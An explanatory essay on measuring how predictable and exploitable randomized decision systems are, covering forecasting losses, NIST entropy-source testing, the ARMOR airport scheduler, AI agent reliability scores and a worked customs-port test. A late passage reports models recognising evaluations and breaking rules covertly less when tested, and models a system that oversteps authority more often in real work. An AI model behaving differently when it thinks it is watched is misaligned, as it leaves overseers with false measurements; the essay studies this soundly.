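A tester can account for what each side knows by having people or programs forecast each decision. One forecaster gets everything the institution knows, and another gets everything the adversary is likely to know. Each assigns a probability to every option before learning what the system did. Each forecaster's penalty is −log₂ of the probability they assigned to the option the system chose.

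If X is what the forecaster knows, q is the forecast and P is the true probability, the expected loss is

E[−log₂ q(A|X)] = H(A|X) + Σₓ P(x) D(x)

D(x) = Σₐ P(a|x) log₂ [P(a|x) / q(a|x)]

D(x), the penalty for a wrong forecast, is never negative, so the expected loss is at least the conditional entropy. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, use this bound to estimate entropies that cannot be calculated directly. They fit a forecaster to the data and treat its loss as an upper bound on the entropy.

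The chief wants an upper bound on his own uncertainty. If his forecaster's loss averages 0.1 bits a night over a long test, his uncertainty is at most about 0.1 bits on nights like those tested. An upper bound on the burglar's uncertainty is of little use to him. If the burglar's forecaster has a loss of 2 bits a night, the burglar's uncertainty is at most 2 bits, which is already the maximum for four options.

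A patrol may seem unpredictable only because the burglar's forecaster is a poor one. Suppose the software generates the year's patrols from a 32-bit seed, and two forecasters each have a copy of it. One just counts how often each sector comes up, and loses 2 bits a night all year. The other tries every possible seed, and loses 2 bits a night for about 16 nights, until the patrols have identified the seed, and almost nothing after that. A test that used only the first forecaster would make the patrol look as unpredictable as possible.

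Even the chief's figure can be misleading, because a confident forecaster can score well until its first mistake. Suppose a forecaster always gives the expected sector 99.9% and splits the rest evenly among the other three. Its loss is 0.0014 bits when it is right and about 11.6 bits when it is wrong. If the car goes somewhere unexpected one night in 200, the true average loss is about 0.06 bits. But a test of 100 nights has a 61% chance of including no such night, in which case the measured loss would be about 40 times too low. Testers can limit the loss from any single mistake to 6.6 bits by forbidding probabilities below 1%.

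It is tempting to subtract the chief's loss from the burglar's and call the result the chief's advantage. The difference is

(burglar's loss) − (chief's loss) = H(A|E) − H(A|I) + (burglar's penalty) − (chief's penalty)

and the penalties can push it either way. If the chief's forecaster never reads the sheet, both lose 2 bits and the apparent advantage is zero, although the true one is 2 bits. If the burglar could have found the seed but his forecaster never searched for it, the apparent advantage is 2 bits and the true one is close to zero. McAllester and Stratos point out that a difference between two upper bounds guarantees nothing in either direction. They still recommend such differences as estimates, because in their simulations these came closer to the truth than methods that aim for a guaranteed lower bound.

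They also proved a limit on those guarantees. It applies to any method that uses N samples to compute a lower bound on the information two quantities share, and that is right at least 99% of the time whatever the source of the data. For any such method with at least 50 samples, there are sources where the true figure is enormous but the method's bound will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A million samples can therefore guarantee at most about 47 bits.

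This doesn't matter for one night's draw, which contains only 2 bits. But a year of independent draws contains 730 bits, and guaranteeing that much from samples alone would take about 10¹⁰⁹ of them, each a year long. A tester can't tell whether the number of possible schedules is large or astronomical until schedules start to repeat. Software with a 32-bit seed can produce about 4.3 billion schedules, and a tester would have to generate about 77,000 of them to have an even chance of seeing a repeat.

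With the 32-bit seed, the correct answer is at most 32 bits, because the nightly draws are not independent. A tester who avoided the problem by assuming independence would multiply 2 bits by 365 and get 730 bits.

### Measuring what an attacker gains

Bits don't tell an institution how much it will lose, so it may prefer to measure exploitability. In the warehouse with goods worth 3 and 1 behind its two gates, a guard who stands at the first gate with probability p has an exploitability of

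max[3(1 − p), p] − 0.75

If the policy is written down, anyone can put p into this formula. Larger games need more computation, but the method is the same.

If an opaque model chooses the gate, the tester has to estimate p. Suppose the model names the first gate on 75 of 100 trials, exactly the best rate. The true probability could easily be anywhere from 66.5% to 83.5%, which puts the exploitability anywhere from zero to about 0.26. More trials would narrow the range, but only for the briefing used in those trials. A different briefing may produce a different probability, and an attacker who can influence the briefing will look for the one that makes the model most exploitable.

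The practical way to test such a system is to have attackers try to exploit it and measure how much the best one gains. The result is a lower bound on what an opponent could gain, because someone else may find a better attack. The Go program KataGo, for example, looked almost impossible to exploit until researchers trained another program to beat it. If the tester also doesn't know how well the best possible policy would do, the institution can at least run the same attackers against two systems and compare the losses.

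A test that uses a weak forecaster overestimates the adversary's uncertainty, and one that uses a weak attacker overestimates how hard the system is to exploit. The institution usually pays for the test, and both errors are in its favour.

Low exploitability also doesn't show that insiders can predict an agent's choices. Suppose one guard chooses a gate each night using a random seed the manager knows, and another spins a wheel in private. If both use the right probabilities, they are equally exploitable, but the manager can predict only the first guard's choices.

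### How random-number generators separate the two

Cryptographers had to solve a similar problem, because a random-number generator must work exactly as its designer specified but produce output that outsiders can't guess. They test the entropy source for unpredictability and the deterministic generator for correct operation. The entropy source draws bits from dedicated hardware or from events such as mouse movements, and the generator expands a short seed made from those bits into as many digits as the user needs.

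The deterministic part of the generator is easy to check because a given seed has only one correct output. *CAVP Testing*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, provides sets of test inputs for this purpose. *ACVP DRBG* (2020), a draft protocol for automated testing, has the testing server supply the seed that the generator must use. This known-answer test of internal predictability needs no statistics, because a single wrong digit is a failure.

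For the entropy source, the rules come from Turan, Barker and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation*. They define entropy relative to what an observer knows before seeing the output, and they use a stricter measure than Shannon's, called min-entropy:

H_min = −log₂ (probability of the most likely output)

If the patrol goes north 70% of the time and to each of the other three sectors 10% of the time, its Shannon entropy is 1.36 bits but its min-entropy is only 0.51 bits. Min-entropy is a better measure of a burglar's chances, because he needs only one good guess.

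A laboratory needs at least a million samples from the source, plus 1,000 samples after each of 1,000 restarts. It needs the restarts because a single long run can hide a serious fault. If the patrol software went back to its factory seed every January, any one year would look random, but a burglar who had kept last year's list would know every patrol. The laboratory therefore estimates entropy both along each restart and across the restarts. If either figure is less than half the initial estimate, the source fails. Otherwise the laboratory uses the lowest of all the estimates, including the designer's own.

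Kelsey, McKay and Turan (2015), in *Predictive Models for Min-Entropy Estimation*, developed estimates that work much like the burglar's forecaster. Programs called predictors try to guess each output from all the earlier ones, and the better they guess, the lower the estimate. *How Random is Your RNG?* explains that some older methods could give huge underestimates, so taking the lowest of several was risky. A predictor that misses a pattern overestimates the source's randomness, so taking the lowest result from several predictors is reasonable.

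None of these programs can prove that a source is random. *Improved Approaches to Online Health Testing in SP800-90 RNGs* (Johnston, 2015), a set of slides by an Intel engineer, states, "You Can't Test for Random". NIST acknowledges that its estimates rest on statistical assumptions that some sources won't meet, and requires designers to give a technical argument for the entropy they claim. The tests are meant to catch sources for which that argument is wrong.

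The deterministic generator's safety also has to be argued for, because its output will pass statistical tests whether or not an enemy has the seed. Its safety depends on the seed being secret and on nobody having a practical way to work backwards from the output. NIST limits how much output one common design may produce before it gets a new seed. Beyond that limit, an attacker could in principle collect enough output to distinguish it from ideal random bits.

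Most of the conditions that make this approach work are missing when a language model makes a decision by sampling.

| What the standard requires of an entropy source | A model that samples its own decisions |
|---|---|
| Documents that explain where the unpredictability comes from | Sampling, rounding and other customers' requests all contribute, and the institution may see none of them |
| Probabilities that stay the same over time | The probabilities change with the input and with each update |
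| A technical argument for the claimed entropy | No accepted theory predicts how evenly a model will choose |
| As much protection as possible from adversaries' knowledge and influence | An adversary may write the input and rent the same model |

The model's choices also can't be checked against a list of right answers. Anyone can compute a generator's correct output from the published method, but no independent calculation shows which containers a port should open. Running the model again with the same seed shows only whether it makes the same choices.

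If the model only estimates risks and ordinary software makes the random draw, the institution can test that software like any other random number generator. The model's estimates remain as hard to test as before, but they no longer have to keep an opponent from predicting the decision.

### What the airport police could measure

Even with a sound random-number generator and a written policy, the police at Los Angeles airport could not easily find out whether ARMOR, the software that randomizes their patrol schedules, made the airport safer. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes ways to evaluate it. Mathematical analysis is inexpensive and exact but depends on its assumptions. Tests at a working airport need fewer assumptions but are expensive and hard to repeat. Computer simulations, laboratory experiments, records of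 normal operation and the judgement of security experts fall between these two.

To check whether the schedule depended heavily on one set of the experts' payoffs, Taylor and colleagues quadrupled the police's loss from every successful attack. The best strategy did not change with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. But they warn that arbitrary changes to the payoffs can change the schedule arbitrarily, so one test doesn't cover every mistake the experts might have made.

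Real people don't always respond perfectly, though the calculations assume they do. In a laboratory game about pirates guarding treasure, volunteers learned the payoffs, chose where to attack, and earned more money if they did well. Some could see the pirates' whole strategy and others could see none of it. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform random ones in every condition. This is better evidence than the calculations alone, but the volunteers may not behave like people who attack airports.

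Records from the airport are harder to interpret. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms, and Pita and colleagues say that the police reported more arrests after they started using the software. But the police also went from one checkpoint a day to several when their budget grew, and more checkpoints would probably find more guns even on a bad schedule. Nobody knows how many weapons the checkpoints missed.

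Taylor and colleagues suggest comparing arrests at checkpoints with arrests by other means over time. If only checkpoint arrests rose, the rise could be attributed more confidently to the checkpoints, but the comparison still wouldn't show whether better scheduling or extra checkpoints caused it. The statistics were too sensitive to give to researchers. Switching the software off on some days would give a clearer answer but might leave travellers less safe. A simulated attack could get someone shot unless some of the guards knew about it beforehand.

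Deterrence is the hardest to measure, because the police would have to count attacks that never happened. Researchers could instead give volunteers a choice of targets, including one with no patrol, and record how often they avoid the airport. The results would show whether the schedule deters people in a game, but would be only limited evidence of whether it deters terrorists.

### Reliability scores for AI agents

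The airport researchers mostly measured what attackers could do. They had little need to ask whether the police could foresee the patrols, since the police had the schedule. Researchers studying AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, have instead concentrated on whether owners can predict what their agents will do.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 problems that required web browsing and file handling, and on 26 customer-service requests to a simulated airline. Each agent attempted each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the provider allowed it. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of data. They concluded that reliability had improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy had risen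 considerably.

One of their twelve measures is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, it scores

(2p − 1)²

An agent gets a consistency score of 1 if it succeeds on all five attempts or fails on all five. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The score is noisy with so few attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but it will average 0.2 over five attempts. Even so, the finding that consistency was low for every model is hard to attribute to noise, because noise tends to raise a low score.

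Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action across attempts but in a different order, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a more capable model varies more because it can solve a problem in more ways. This variation may be harmless when every method is acceptable, but it makes auditing harder.

On such a measure, the chief's random patrol would look unreliable. If each night's patrol counts as one attempt, two attempts match only a quarter of the time, so the patrol would score 0.25 for consistency of actions. A car that goes north every night would score 1. The institution can avoid this by fixing the seed during the test, or by checking whether each draw stays within its limits.

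Rabanser and colleagues also measure predictability, which they define as how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. An agent that is 80% confident should succeed 80% of the time. They ask for this confidence after the agent has finished, so it can help a person decide whether to check the work but not plan around it. An agent could judge its own success perfectly while its owner had no idea which files it would open. Stated confidence has become more accurate in recent models, but on the web-browsing tasks it doesn't separate successes from failures noticeably better than before.

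The tests can be flawed. The airline benchmark originally had 50 tasks, of which 24 contained errors such as wrong answers in the key. Removing these tasks improved many agents' scores, especially on confidence, because agents no longer lost points for being sure of a correct answer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents can also change with the sample of tasks, the software around the agent and the judge that marks the results. When an institution chooses between two agents on a small difference in score, that difference may come from the sample of tasks rather than from the agents.

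Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks outside their study, so a high score doesn't show how a system would perform against an adversary. Assessing attacks separately can leave gaps. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* describes a security team that looks for ordinary software flaws in a robot and a safety board that approves its mechanical parts. Both may be satisfied even though neither has checked whether an attacker could make the robot move dangerously by altering what its sensors detect.

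### Why a good result may not last

Measuring rare failures takes very large tests. If a system completes N independent trials without a failure, the institution can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. It needs 3,000 clean trials to support a claim that the rate is below one in a thousand, and 3 million for one in a million. The claim applies only to cases like those in the test. If a phrase that causes a failure turns up by chance once in a million messages, an ordinary test will probably miss it, but a fraudster who discovers the phrase can put it in every message.

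Because the system or its surroundings may change, the *Framework* makes approval conditional on continued checks, with new tests at fixed intervals or after certain events. An update to a rented model should count as such an event, so the vendor would need to announce it.

A forecasting test also gives the adversary's side a fixed amount of information and time, but a real adversary collects more information every week. With the 32-bit seed, the burglar's best forecaster has a loss of 2 bits on the first night and almost none on the thirtieth, so a monthly average doesn't show when the patrol stopped being secret. A tester should report the loss after different periods of observation. The test should also allow an attacker to try again after the institution fixes the first weakness, because defences that stopped the known attacks on Go programs failed against new ones.

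A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, reported that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated. The two organisations also found evidence that this awareness made the models less likely to break rules covertly, so the tests may have caused some of the good behaviour they recorded.

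Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of its real tasks for tests. It oversteps its authority in 5% of the tasks it believes are real and never in the others. The tester will measure a rate of 1%, while the rate in service is 4.5%. Running more tests of the same kind will only measure the 1% more precisely. An adversary who has only watched the system at work will have the more accurate figure. Even after thorough testing, the institution can therefore predict its own system less accurately than its opponent can.

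More realistic tests help, but a tester can't be sure that a model hasn't recognised one, since it may do so without writing that it has. Comparing test results with records from real work is safer. If the model oversteps four times as often in real work, the institution should distrust the tests even if it can't find out how the model recognised them.

### A test for a port

A customs agency could combine these methods. Suppose its model labels 90% of containers low risk and the other 10% high risk. Under the agency's approved policy, officers open 5% of the low-risk containers and 50% of the high-risk ones. Ordinary software selects which ones to open by drawing a new random number for each container from a private source. The agency could test the system as follows.

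1. **Write down what the test covers.** This includes the version of the model, its instructions, the policy and the limits. The agency also lists what smugglers are likely to know, such as the cargo declarations they write themselves, which of their containers officers opened, and how the commercial version of the model behaves.

2. **Check the draw.** A second program, written independently, should produce the same list of containers from the same random numbers and labels. A specialist also reviews where those numbers come from and who can see them.

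3. **Forecast 10,000 decisions.** One team gets the agency's information, including the random numbers. It can work on each day's cargo after the day is over, as long as nobody tells it which containers officers opened, so the test doesn't create another person who could leak tomorrow's draw. Another team gets only what is on the smugglers' list. Neither may give an outcome less than 1%.

4. **Attack the system.** A third team tries to get 200 containers of fake contraband labelled low risk, with several months to learn from its failures. The fake shipments travel with ordinary cargo and ordinary paperwork, to give the model as few clues as possible.

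5. **Compare and repeat.** The agency checks every decision against the limits, compares the model's labels in the test with those in normal service, and runs the test again after any update.

Suppose the first team loses an average of 0.02 bits per container and the second loses 0.41. The first result suggests that the agency can foresee its own decisions on ordinary cargo. The second, by itself, shows only that smugglers with this information face at most about 0.41 bits of uncertainty. With 10,000 containers, the sampling error on the 0.41 figure is about 0.02 bits.

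Because ordinary software makes the draw, the agency can also calculate a lower bound. A smuggler who knew the whole policy and every label, but none of the random numbers, would still face 0.29 bits of uncertainty about a low-risk container and 1 bit about a high-risk one. His average would be

0.9 × 0.29 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.36 bits

No outsider can do better than this on average without obtaining the random numbers or finding a flaw in how the software produces them. The smugglers' uncertainty is therefore between about 0.36 and 0.41 bits, and the agency's advantage is at least about 0.34. Forecasting could not have established the lower bound of 0.36. If the model itself had chosen which containers to open, the agency would have only the upper bound of 0.41, which a better forecaster might reduce.

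The agency may still do badly against the attack. Suppose the third team gets 180 of its 200 containers labelled low risk. Officers would then open about 19 of the 200, or 9.5%, the same rate as for ordinary cargo. The model's labels would not have helped catch this team, and real smugglers might do even better. The agency's advantage in bits would be unchanged, because it measures how well smugglers can foresee the draw, not how often officers open the right container. To catch more contraband, the agency would have to improve the labels or open more of the containers labelled low risk.
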